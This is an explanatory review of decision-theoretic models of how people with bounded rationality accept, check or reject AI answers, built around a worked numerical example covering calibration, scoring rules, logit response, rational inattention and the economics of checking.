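# Modelling Users with Bounded Rationality in the Verification and Evaluation of AI Outputs

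## Accepting, checking or rejecting an AI answer: the ideal user

In research on AI evaluation, a user model is a description, usually mathematical, of how a person acts on an AI system's output. The simplest model is an ideal user, who understands everything on the screen and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Real people misread confidence figures, skip checks, hold wrong beliefs about how accurate a system is, and sometimes press the wrong button. Models of bounded rationality include these limits. They matter for verification (any procedure a person uses to establish whether an output is correct) and evaluation (any measurement of how good a system is), because a guarantee or score that holds for the ideal user may not hold for real users.

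The ideal user is a model from statistical decision theory and information economics, and most models of a limited user change one part of it.

### The decision problem

*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) defines a decision problem in a way that fits most studies of AI-assisted choice. The problem has a state θ (the fact the user does not know), a set of actions a, and a payoff u(a, θ) for each action in each state. Before acting, the user sees a signal v, such as an AI answer, a stated confidence or an explanation. A joint distribution π(v, θ) gives the probability of each pair of signal and state.

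A user asks an AI system a question with a definite answer. The state is whether the AI's answer is right or wrong. The user's payoff is 1 for accepting a right answer, -4 for accepting a wrong one, and 0 for rejecting either. The user can also run a perfect check, which subtracts 0.3 from the payoff and reveals the state, and then accept a right answer or reject a wrong one. The probability that the answer is right, given everything the user has seen, is p.

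| Action | Answer right | Answer wrong | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −4 | p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check first | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.3 |

The best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given the signal:

a*(v) = argmax over a of Σ_θ π(θ | v) u(a, θ)

Here π(θ | v) is the posterior, the probability of each state θ once the user has seen the signal v. Bayes' rule gives it as π(v, θ) divided by the total probability of v. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (Simeone, 2026) shows that a user who cares only about the average payoff needs only the posterior from the signal, so a single number, p, is enough in the example.

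Checking beats rejecting when p − 0.3 > 0, or p > 0.3. Accepting beats checking when 5p − 4 > p − 0.3, which rearranges to 4p > 3.7, or p > 0.925. The ideal user therefore rejects when p is below 0.3, checks when it is between 0.3 and 0.925, and accepts without checking when it is above 0.925. At the two boundaries the user is indifferent. If there is no way to check, the user accepts when 5p − 4 > 0, or p > 0.8, and rejects when p is below 0.8.

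Even an answer that is 90% likely to be right is worth checking, because accepting it yields 0.5 on average and checking it yields 0.6. More generally, if accepting a wrong answer subtracts λ from the payoff and a check subtracts c, the checking band, the range of probabilities for which checking is best, runs from c to 1 − c/λ. Lowering c widens the band at both ends, and raising λ widens it at the top. The ends meet at c = λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.8 here, so checking is never worthwhile when c is above 0.8.

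Similar payoffs apply when a model decides whether to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A mistake then loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer gains 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. With t = 0.8 the loss is 4, as in the example. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the same scheme as a training reward, in which a fixed penalty λ implies a fixed confidence threshold. By the arithmetic above, this threshold is λ/(1 + λ). An earlier training method, TruthRL, sets λ = 1, which gives a threshold of 50%. If the training works as intended, such a model will give answers in which it has 60% confidence. A user with the payoffs in the table should check those answers, or reject them if checking is impossible.

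### What a signal is worth

Suppose the AI system attaches a badge to every answer. Half the answers carry a badge of "95%" and are right 95% of the time. The other half carry "55%" and are right 55% of the time, so 75% of all answers are right.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, supply the quantities for valuing such a badge. The rational baseline is the expected payoff of an ideal user who must act without the signal. The rational benchmark is the expected payoff of an ideal user who has it, and the value of information is the difference:

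- Rational baseline: R₀ = max over a of Σ_θ π(θ) u(a, θ)
- Rational benchmark: R_V = Σ_v π(v) · [max over a of Σ_θ π(θ | v) u(a, θ)]
- Value of information: Δ = R_V − R₀

With the signal, the user can choose a different action for each badge instead of one action for all answers. The user can still choose the same action for both badges, so Δ is never negative.

We first leave out the option to check. Without the badge, accepting everything would earn 5(0.75) − 4 = −0.25, so the ideal user rejects everything and the baseline is 0. With the badge, the user accepts the 95% answers, which earn 0.75 each, and rejects the others. This gives a benchmark of 0.375, and since the baseline is 0, the badge is also worth 0.375.

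If the user can also check answers, then without the badge they check every one and earn an average of 0.45. With the badge, they accept the 95% answers and check the 55% ones. The checked answers earn 0.25 each, and the overall average is 0.5. The badge is as accurate as before but is now worth only 0.05, because checking takes little effort and makes most of the badge redundant. The value of a confidence display therefore depends on what else its user can do, and can't be determined by measuring the display alone.

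Wu and colleagues' example has the same structure. Someone must decide whether to salt a car park before a cold night. Failing to salt loses 100 points if it freezes, and salting loses 10 if it does not. The expected low is always 5°C, but the spread around it varies from night to night. Without a forecast, the ideal agent never salts and averages −7.96 points. A display that conveys the spread raises this average to −5.69, a gain of 2.27 points. Displaying only the expected low adds nothing, because it is 5°C every night. If a study paid participants $1 plus a cent per point, perfect use of the best display would raise the expected payment from 92.0 to 94.3 cents, so a participant who ignored the display would hardly notice the difference.

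The display of the mean is an extreme case of a garbling, a signal that someone could produce from another signal by adding noise or discarding detail. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) gives the formal version. Let P(v | θ) be the probability of signal v in state θ, and Q(w | θ) the same for a second kind of signal, w. Then Q is a garbling of P if there is a random rule g, which never looks at the state, such that

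Q(w | θ) = Σ_v g(w | v) P(v | θ) for every w and θ.

A fault that swaps the two badges on a random quarter of answers is a rule of this kind. Answers with the better badge are then right 85% of the time, and answers with the worse badge are right 65% of the time. If the user cannot check answers, the value of the badge falls from 0.375 to 0.125. If the user can check, it falls to zero, because both percentages lie inside the checking band and the user checks the answer whichever badge it has.

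The statistician David Blackwell proved that a garbling never helps an ideal user. He also proved the converse, that if every ideal user does at least as well with P as with Q, whatever the payoffs, then Q must be a garbling of P. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of an earlier result on such comparisons and removed its restriction to finitely many outcomes. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) outlines the argument for the converse. If Q is not a garbling of P, a separating hyperplane yields a decision problem and a prior for which an ideal user earns strictly more with Q than with P. In many pairs of signals, neither is a garbling of the other, so which is better depends on the payoffs.

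The theorem assumes that reading takes no time or effort. A one-line summary of an explanation is a garbling of the explanation, so the ideal user never gains from getting the summary instead, though a person who would have skimmed the full explanation might.

### Calibration and proper scoring rules

The badges in the example have a convenient property: their figures are true frequencies. This is calibration. A stated probability q is calibrated if, among all the answers that carry q, a fraction q are right:

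Pr(right | stated probability = q) = q, for every q that the system states.

Calibration lets a user act on a stated probability without adjusting it. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example in which carrying an umbrella on a dry day brings a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one brings a loss of 0.9, so the best rule is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. A user who has only a calibrated forecast does best by applying the same rule to the forecast probability, even if a better forecast is possible.

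A calibrated forecast is not necessarily useful. A badge reading "75%" on every answer is perfectly calibrated if 75% of the answers are correct, but its value of information is zero. Conversely, *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) gives a case in which a miscalibrated forecast does at least as well as a calibrated but uninformative one in every decision problem.

An overconfident badge lowers the user's payoff only when it moves the user across a decision threshold. Suppose the two badges in the running example read "99%" and "85%" while the true rates stay at 95% and 55%. An ideal user who knows the joint distribution translates the figures back to the true rates and loses nothing. A user who takes the figures at face value and cannot check accepts everything, since both exceed 0.8, and averages −0.25, which is worse than having no badge. If the same user can check,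 the payoff is the full 0.5, because checking is the best choice at both 85% and 55%.

A scoring rule is a function S that gives a report or an action a score once the outcome is known, so the payoff table is itself one. When the report is a probability, one wants a rule that makes honesty the best policy. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if reporting one's true belief q maximises the expected score:

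E[S(q, θ)] ≥ E[S(r, θ)] for every alternative report r, where θ follows q.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting your true belief gives a better expected score than any other report. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. His rule gives a penalty of (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better here, but Waghmare and Ziegel warn that the literature uses both signs. Someone who believes an answer is 70% likely to be right expects a penalty of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting certainty. Under the absolute error |r − y|, which is not proper, the same person expects a penalty of 0.42 from reporting 0.7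 and only 0.30 from claiming certainty, and so has a reason to exaggerate.

Proper scores also capture differences that calibration misses. The badge that always reads "75%" and the original pair are both calibrated, but the expected Brier penalty is 0.1875 for the single badge and 0.1475 for the pair. The payoff table also yields a proper scoring rule, as any set of payoffs does if the user best-responds to the reported belief.

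### What the ideal user has to get right

The ideal user knows the joint distribution, reads the signal perfectly, computes the best action and then carries it out. Each of these can fail while the other three hold. With the original badges and the option to check, the benchmark is 0.5, and the failures look like this:

- Knowledge: a user who has met the system only on easy questions believes that the 55% answers are nearly always right, accepts everything and averages −0.25.
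- Reading: a user who overlooks the badge but knows the overall rate of 75% checks everything and averages 0.45.
- Computation: a user who reads 55% correctly, but reasons that "more likely right than wrong" is good enough, accepts everything and averages −0.25.
- Action: a user who means to check every 55% answer but absent-mindedly accepts one in ten of them averages 0.425.

The mistaken belief and the mistaken calculation produce identical behaviour, so we cannot distinguish them by counting accepted answers. But the user with the mistaken belief needs to see the system's track record, while the user with the mistaken calculation needs to be told that an error loses four times as much as a right answer gains.

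Hullman and colleagues similarly divide lost payoff into four parts. Prior loss comes from wrong starting beliefs, and receiver loss from misreading the signal. Updating loss comes from departures from Bayes' rule, and optimisation loss from failing to take the best action given one's beliefs, including through lapses of attention. Misunderstanding the task can contribute to all four. Logit response, a model of noisy choice, relaxes only the assumption that people take the best action given their beliefs.

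Knowledge of the distribution is probably the most demanding of the four assumptions. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) observes that real-world decision makers do not generally have perfect information about the process that generates their data. A calibrated badge makes this assumption less demanding because it gives the user the posterior directly, but the user still has to know that the badge is calibrated.

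A user can also depart from the thresholds without making an error. The ideal user maximises the average payoff, but Simeone also considers a risk-averse agent, who maximises the payoff attainable with some fixed probability. If that probability is 90% in the running example, rejecting is best below p = 0.9, because the user can be 90% sure of only −4 from accepting and −0.3 from checking. From 0.9 upwards, accepting is best because it secures 1. This user never checks, and an observer who assumed risk neutrality would attribute that to neglect.

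### Bounded rationality

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon introduced the alternative to this ideal. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has ample knowledge of his environment, has stable preferences, and can calculate which action is best. Simon found no evidence that people perform such calculations in situations of any complexity. He proposed replacing economic man's rationality with a kind compatible with the information and computing capacity that people actually have. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon recalled that his early work had defined bounded rationality mostly by what it lacked: "rationality is bounded when it falls short of omniscience."

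His positive account rests on search and satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Someone selling a house could in principle compute the best acceptance price for each day, but this requires nearly complete information about the probability of every later offer. An ordinary seller sets a high price and adjusts it as offers come in.

Simon distinguished this from optimising with a search cost added. The economist George Stigler had modelled buyers who search until the marginal cost equals the marginal return. Simon objected that such a buyer has to estimate costs and returns in a situation already too complex to optimise. The running example follows Stigler's approach. Its user knows exactly what a check is worth and that it costs 0.3, so adding a verification cost does not by itself make a user boundedly rational.

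Work on AI users generally applies the word "bounded" to anyone whose perception, beliefs, attention or choices fall short of best response. This is wider than Simon's sense and closer to what the economist Gary Becker called irrational, which, as Simon notes in the lecture, was any deviation from utility maximisation. The two senses differ for a user who follows a rule of thumb, such as "accept anything marked 90% or more and check the rest". With the original badges, this user gets the full benchmark of 0.5 without calculating anything. The rule loses 0.02 on an answer marked 92%, and the full 0.3 on a hopeless answer, which it checks needlessly. Whether the rule is good depends on which answers the system tends to produce.

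## How models represent a user's limits

A model of a bounded user starts with the ideal user and weakens one part, such as what the user knows or how they turn beliefs into actions. The running example makes these models easy to compare. Accepting an answer brings 1 if it is right and −4 if it is wrong, rejecting it brings 0, and a perfect check subtracts 0.3. Half the answers have a badge of "95%" and half have a badge of "55%", and both badges are accurate. The ideal user averages 0.5 per answer.

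### Misinformed, misoptimising and uninformed users

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) needed a theory of limited users to make sense of explanations. An AI system computes an explanation from its prediction and its input, such as a chest X-ray. If the user already has both, the explanation is a garbling of what they have, and Guo and colleagues prove that it cannot raise an ideal user's payoff. Anyone who offers an explanation to such a user therefore assumes that the user falls short of the ideal.

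A misinformed user sees a garbled version of the signal but responds to it as well as possible. Mistaking one badge for the other on a random quarter of answers has the same effect as having the badges swapped that often, so the user checks everything and averages 0.45. The definition assumes that users know how often they misread. A user who misreads as often without knowing it accepts whatever looks like a 95% answer and averages only 0.30.

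A misoptimising user has the right beliefs but chooses noisily, by a softmax function that gives better actions higher probabilities. Guo and colleagues suggest that an explanation can help this user judge whether the AI is right. In their sketch, the user follows the AI with a probability equal to the chance that it is right, and otherwise makes the noisy choice. In a task with two labels and one point for the correct one, the AI's label might be 90% likely to be correct. The noisy choice alone would then match the AI 69% of the time and be correct 65% of the time. With the explanation, these figures would rise to 97% and 88%.

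An uninformed user knows nothing about how inputs or predictions relate to the truth. They have no grounds for judging an explanation, so it helps only if it directly conveys something about the state, such as the probability that the AI is right. In the running example, an uninformed user who does not trust the printed figures treats every answer as equally likely to be right or wrong, so they check every answer, or reject every answer if they cannot check.

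Stated beliefs could distinguish these users even where their choices may not. A misoptimising user would correctly report 95% or 55% but sometimes act against that belief. A misinformed user would report 85% or 65%, and an uninformed user would always report 50%. However, the definitions are loose. Any amount of garbling makes a user misinformed, so the label alone implies only that they do no better than the ideal user. The softmax formula, by contrast, is too rigid. It has no parameter for how noisy the user is, so writing the same payoffs in cents instead of dollars would change the predicted behaviour.

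### Logit response

Logit response adds the missing parameter. If U(a | v) is the expected payoff of action a given the signal v, the user chooses a with probability

P(a | v) = exp(β U(a | v)) / Σ_b exp(β U(b | v)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The precision β is zero for a user who picks at random, and the user approaches best response as β grows. For an answer that is 90% likely to be right, accepting is worth 0.5, checking 0.6 and rejecting 0:

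| Precision β | Accept | Check | Reject | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Best response | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

As precision rises from 1 to 5, the user mostly stops rejecting, which was the mistake with the larger loss. The user still accepts without checking about as often as before, because accepting loses only 0.1 relative to checking. A study that recorded only how often people accept without checking would find no difference between users at these two levels of precision.

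The parameter β is meaningful only relative to the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by five has the same effect as multiplying β by five, so users in a logit model make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A researcher who does not know the payoffs can infer only the product of β and the payoffs from users' choices.

When the payoffs are known, the model is easy to estimate and test. The logarithm of the odds between two actions is β times the difference in their expected payoffs, which for accepting against checking is β(4p − 3.7). A researcher can vary p and plot the log-odds, which should lie on a straight line with slope 4β that crosses zero at p = 0.925. The same β should also fit accepting against rejecting. If the line crosses zero at 0.8, for example, the user has a bias towards accepting that no value of β can produce.

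One derivation of the logit formula adds an independent random error to each payoff and has the user pick the action with the largest total. The choice probabilities are logit only if the errors follow an extreme-value distribution, and Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, observe that there is no clear economic or psychological reason why they should. Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, instead start with a decision maker who has a default probability p₀(a) for each action a and is penalized for moving away from these defaults, in proportion to the information this takes. The best balance between payoff and penalty is to choose a with probability proportional to p₀(a) exp(β U(a)), which is plain logit when the defaults are equal. When β is near zero, this user follows their defaults, which need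 not be random.

Theorists also like logit response because it is smooth. At precision 5, raising p from 0.92 to 0.93 moves the share of accepted answers from 46% to 51%, whereas the ideal user would switch from checking all of them to accepting all of them. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, need this kind of smoothness for one of their guarantees. To support it as natural behaviour, they point to a long-standing economic theory in which people make slight errors in choosing. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) instead considers a fully strategic user who commits to responding this way to get a more robust guarantee. On that reading, the formula is advice to users, so evidence about how people actually behave doesn't count against it.

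As a description of behaviour, logit response has two well-known oddities. It treats every action as distinct, even when two are the same. Suppose the interface gains a second check button identical to the first. At p = 0.9 and precision 1, the share of answers checked rises from 41% to 58%, so under the model a designer could increase checking just by duplicating the button. The economist Gérard Debreu made this objection in 1960. The formula also gives every action some probability, even very bad ones. An option that takes as much effort as a check, reveals nothing and then rejects the answer is worse than plain rejection in every state, but under the formula the same user would choose it 14% of the time.

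Logit noise affects which action the user picks, not how well they carry it out. Representing a user who decides to check but checks badly requires a separate parameter, execution reliability.

### Rational inattention

In a rational inattention model, users make errors because they read incompletely. They can learn as much as they like about the state, but learning takes effort, so they choose what to learn about and how much. The economist Christopher Sims introduced the approach, and Matějka and McKay applied it to choices among separate actions.

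The model measures learning by the fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The user maximises the expected payoff minus κ times the expected fall in entropy, where κ is the unit cost of information. The total cost of learning can be interpreted as proportional to the expected number of questions if the user learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed cost each.

Matějka and McKay prove that the optimal strategy has the form

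P(a | θ) = P₀(a) exp(u(a, θ)/κ) / Σ_b P₀(b) exp(u(b, θ)/κ).

Here P₀(a) is the probability of choosing a before the user has looked at anything, averaged over states. It is part of the solution and depends on the user's prior beliefs and on κ, whereas Evans and Prokopenko take the default as given. If the actions are interchangeable in the user's prior beliefs, P₀(a) is the same for every action and the formula becomes plain logit with β = 1/κ. Even then, logit response uses expected payoffs given what the user believes, while this model uses the payoffs in the actual state, which the user has only partly discovered.

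The weights matter a great deal for someone reading AI answers. Remove the perfect check from the running example and let the user read each answer as carefully as they like, at κ = 1 with entropy in natural-log units. The formula then gives:

| Answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted errors per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 82% | 3% | 7 |
| 90% | 94% | 10% | 10 |
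| 95% | 98% | 22% | 11 |
| 99% | 100% | 100% | 10 |

As the system becomes more accurate, the user reads less carefully, and above 98.8% accuracy they stop reading. The system makes far fewer errors, but the number that get through does not fall. Reading less is still not a mistake by the user, because their payoff net of reading effort rises in every row. Below 36.4% accuracy, they reject everything unread. The model therefore has the same three zones as the ideal user, except that in the middle zone the user reads partially instead of checking perfectly.

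An evaluator who looks only at decisions will overestimate how well this user does. At 90% accuracy the decisions are worth 0.81 on average, but subtracting 0.18 for the reading leaves 0.63. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) makes the general point that treating acquired information as given overstates how much people benefit from it.

Unlike in logit, users in this model ignore an option they know is a duplicate and never choose one that is worse than another in every state. They may also drop options that are merely unpromising. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) describes how some weights fall to zero, leaving a smaller consideration set that contains only the options the user ever chooses. Similarly, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* suggests that a user who receives a set of candidate labels from an AI system might check only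 a few of them.

People sometimes end up with an option that is plainly worse than another. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) accounts for this by assuming that identifying the options takes attention, as identifying the state does. A user can then end up with a dominated outcome without deliberately choosing it. This adds only one parameter to the model.

Blackwell's result that making a signal less informative never helps its user also no longer holds when interpreting the signal takes attention. Standard advice is to train a model to predict probabilities and let each user apply their own preferences. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) accepts this for users who can interpret a probability without effort. If interpreting it takes attention, building the preferences into the training can be better, because it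 makes the output less informative but easier to use. Whether to show "93%" or "check this" therefore depends on how much effort users need to interpret the number.

*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) shows that estimating the cost of information requires one observed factor that shifts payoffs and another that shifts the cost of information without changing the known payoffs. Wang applies this to data from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers decide whether to take short paid tasks. The posted pay shifts the payoff, and the clarity of the task description shifts the cost of finding out what the work involves. For each level of clarity, the share of workers who accept at each wage gives a distribution of implied reservation wages. Costly information narrows this distribution, so a researcher can infer the cost by comparing it with the widest distribution,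 where information is nearly free.

Estimated costs were close to zero when the description specified both what to do and how much of it. At the estimated costs, workers took 2.6% of tasks on average. In the model's simulations, halving the costs raises this share to 8.9% and lowers the elasticity of task-taking with respect to pay from 0.287 to 0.068. Removing the costs entirely raises the share to 12.9% and lowers the elasticity to 0.037. The elasticity probably falls because workers rely heavily on the posted pay when they know little else about a task. Users who find answers hard to read might rely on a stated confidence in the same way. An experiment could test this by varying both the bonus for a correct decision and the effort of opening the sources.

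The evidence for the general idea is fairly good. Wang cites laboratory experiments by Dean and Neligh (2023) in which participants' choices were broadly consistent with optimal learning under some cost of information. The entropy formula is a stronger assumption. Simon's objection to optimal search also applies, because deciding how best to allocate attention is harder than the user's original decision.

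### Limited precision

A user may also read a probability correctly but act on a rounded version of it. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, study users who round a forecast to a multiple of 1/m and then choose the best action for the rounded figure. These users can round down, or round randomly to one of the two neighbouring multiples, with probabilities that make the rounded figure equal the original forecast on average.

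Rounding can do more damage than it seems. If the user in the running example rounds down to tenths, every forecast from 0.9 to just below 1 becomes 0.9, which is under the acceptance threshold of 0.925, so the user checks every answer that is not certain. With the two badges, the user then averages 0.45. Random rounding raises the average to 0.475, because half of the 95% forecasts round up to 1 and the user accepts those answers. Rounding to hundredths loses nothing in this example.

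Bairaktari and colleagues nevertheless recommend rounding. If a system gives a different probability every time, a finite record contains only one case of each, and in hindsight one can always find a better action for that case. Rounding groups similar forecasts, which gives the user enough cases to learn whether the probabilities can be trusted. They point out that this only requires users to change behaviour they control. They leave open whether logit response and other smooth rules could serve the same purpose.

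An experimenter could detect rounding by varying the stated confidence in small steps. A user who rounds down changes behaviour only when the confidence crosses a grid point. A user who rounds randomly to tenths never accepts a 90% answer, but accepts a steadily growing share of answers as confidence rises from 90% to 100%. The logit user with precision 5, by contrast, accepts 37% of answers at 90%. The model includes no account of where the grid comes from, and people may well use uneven categories such as "doubtful" and "almost certain". Higher stakes also do not make the user more careful if the grid is fixed.

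### Biased updating and monotone response

So far the user has had no opinion about the answer beyond what the signal conveys. Often they do. Let h be the user's own probability that the answer is right and b the AI's stated confidence. If right and wrong answers are equally common and the two judgements rest on independent evidence, a simple model of updating is

log[p/(1 − p)] = w_h log[h/(1 − h)] + w_b log[b/(1 − b)].

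Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. A user who overweights their own judgement has w_h above 1, or w_b below it.

Suppose the AI is 95% confident in its answer and the user gives it a 30% chance of being right. Combining the two correctly gives 89%, so a user who cannot check should accept the answer. A user who gives their own view double weight gets 78% instead and rejects the answer, which is worth 0.45 on average. If a check is available, the bias makes no difference, because both figures are in the range where checking is best.

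Estimating the weights requires knowing the user's probability both before and after they see the AI's. The user's final actions are not enough, because giving the AI a low weight can lead to the same actions as believing it is less accurate than claimed. A measured weight below 1 is not necessarily a bias, since if the user and the AI rely on the same evidence, giving both full weight would count that evidence twice.

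Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, make a weaker assumption about how people combine their own confidence with the AI's. They assume a monotone user, who never becomes less likely to act when either confidence rises. They call this behaviour rational, but prove that in some cases every monotone rule is worse than the best possible rule, even when the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence is a sensible guide.

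A small example shows how this happens. Of 120 answers, the AI marks 60 as "90%" and 60 as "60%", and the user sorts them by whether they look right:

| AI's confidence | Look right to the user | Look doubtful to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14 of 20 are right | 40 of 40 are right |
| 60% | 27 of 30 are right | 9 of 30 are right |

The AI is calibrated, since 54 of the 60 answers it marks 90% are right, as are 36 of the 60 it marks 60%. The user's impressions are also informative. Of the answers that look right to the user, 82% are right, against 70% of the others. But answers marked 90% that also look right are often wrong, perhaps because they include fluent mistakes. If the user can't check answers, the best rule is to accept the doubtful-looking ones marked 90% and the good-looking ones marked 60%, and reject the rest. This earns 0.46 per answer. A monotone user can't accept either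 of these groups without also accepting the good-looking answers marked 90%, and so earns at most 0.375.

The AI's confidence is calibrated on average across the user's impressions but not within each one. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore propose aligning the AI's confidence with the user's, so that the share of right answers never falls when both confidences rise. If the share never falls by more than α, except in a small fraction of cases, some monotone rule performs nearly as well as the best rule. Their bound on the loss is 7α with the payoffs used here. Calibrating the AI's confidence separately for each level of the user's confidence achieves this alignment.

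Data from four decision tasks also showed better decisions where alignment was better, although four tasks are a small sample. People's trust rose with the displayed confidence, as monotone response predicts. But this assumption is easy to satisfy because it rules out only reversals, and it cannot predict how often a user will accept an answer. A researcher could refute it by showing that acceptance falls as the AI's confidence rises while everything else, including the user's own confidence, stays the same.

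### Telling the models apart

Four of these users behave identically with the original badges. Each checks every answer and averages 0.45.

| User | Why they check the 95% answers | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | They misread a quarter of the badges and know it | A more legible badge |
| Uninformed | They have no idea whether the figures mean anything | The system's track record |
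| Inattentive | Reading the badge takes more effort than the 0.05 it is worth | A badge that takes less effort to read |
| Rounding down | They treat 95% as 90% | Advice to accept anything above 92.5% |

More observations of the same kind would never separate them, but changing the situation might. If every payoff is ten times as large, the badge is worth 0.5 and the inattentive user may start to read it, while the other three behave as before. Publishing the track record should change only the uninformed user's behaviour.

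Some pairs of models are harder to separate. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) describes results in which a person who gathers evidence bit by bit until they are ready to choose has the same choice probabilities as a rationally inattentive one, given a suitable cost of attention. Telling the two apart would require other data, such as response times. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* finds that, in generic settings, rational inattention places no restriction on the kind of information people end up with if the researcher leaves the cost of attention unspecified.

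The identification problem is most serious for logit response, because so much work relies on it. Its errors are random, and a worse action is always less likely than a better one. Many real errors do not follow this pattern. For example, the user from the previous section accepts every answer that is more likely right than wrong, and so accepts both badges. On the 55% answers, accepting is the worst of the three actions, and no positive precision makes it the most common. A researcher who fits logit response to this user's choices gets a best estimate of β = 0, which implies that the user chooses at random, although they are perfectly consistent. The researcher might then conclude that the user needs to concentrate, rather than to be reminded of the payoffs.

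Defenders can add a bias to the formula. In Evans and Prokopenko's version, for example, a user's default might be to accept 80% of the time, check 10% of the time and reject 10% of the time. At precision 1 this user accepts half of the 55% answers, which is the right kind of systematic error. But the researcher has to estimate the default probabilities, and with enough freedom in setting them, the model can fit almost any average behaviour.

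Another defence is that the mechanism may not matter. Evans and Prokopenko concede that an information cost does not explain where people's limits come from, which may trouble a psychologist more than an economist. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) argues that engineers care less about how people make decisions than about predicting those decisions accurately and in new contexts. It also reports that, given enough data, machine learning predicts human choices better than psychological models do, though psychological theory is likely to improve the predictions further.

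This is a good defence when testing whether a guarantee holds despite small random slips, since almost any smooth noise will do for that. It is much weaker when choosing a remedy, because a new badge, warning or incentive changes the context, and two models that fit the old choices equally well can make opposite predictions about how users will choose in the new one.

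## Whether users check AI answers, and what changes it

The ideal user in the running example rejects answers that are less than 30% likely to be right, accepts those above 92.5% and checks everything in between. Surveys suggest that many people often don't check. Whether that is a mistake depends on how wide the checking range is for them, which can be much narrower than in the example.

### How the checking range moves

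The example assumes that a check costs 0.3 and finds every error, that accepting a wrong answer loses 4, and that the user knows p, the probability that the answer is right. Changing one of these at a time gives:

| Change | Reject when p is below | Accept unchecked when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.925 |
| A check costs 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| A check misses one error in five | 0.61 | 0.91 |
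| A check misses half of all errors | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| A wrong answer loses 40 | 0.30 | 0.993 |
| The user overestimates p by 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.825 |
| The user underestimates p by 0.1 | 0.40 | never |

A small rise in the cost of checking can sharply change how often someone checks, because the values of p for real answers are not spread evenly. With the 95% and 55% badges, the ideal user checks every answer if a check costs less than 0.2, half of them if it costs between 0.2 and 0.55, and none if it costs more.

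Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, gives the payoff of a check that detects an error only with probability η. In the running example it is

p − 4(1 − p)(1 − η) − c,

where c is the cost of the check. The user still accepts every right answer, but also accepts the wrong ones that the check misses. Such a check is worthwhile for some answers only if c is below 0.8η, so a check that costs 0.3 has to catch more than 37.5% of errors. Even a check that misses one error in five changes what to do with the 55% answers. Checking them now loses 0.11 on average, so the ideal user rejects them, accepts the 95% answers and never checks anything. This earns 0.375 per answer. Someone who believes the check is perfect goes on checking the 55% answers and earns 0.32.

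A user who misjudges p can make the wrong choice even with the right thresholds. A user who overestimates p by ten points accepts answers unchecked when they are really 82.5% to 92.5% likely to be right, which loses up to 0.4 per answer. A user who underestimates p by ten points never accepts an answer unchecked. This loses at most 0.3 per answer, because the only loss is the needless check itself.

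Over-optimism may also be harder to unlearn, since a user who accepts answers unchecked sees fewer of the errors. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or use it and verify it. The simulation assumes, without testing it on people, that they learn the AI's true performance when they verify, and that otherwise they learn less and get too favourable an impression. Designers of automated checking face the same problem. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses a fast, unreliable score to decide whether to accept an AI's answer, reject it or send it to a slow, reliable check. Its algorithm also sends a small random share of the confident cases to the reliable check, because otherwise there would be no way to detect that the acceptance threshold was too low. *Online Verification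 of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) keeps this random checking in a version that chooses among several fast scores. A user could likewise check an occasional answer that looks fine.

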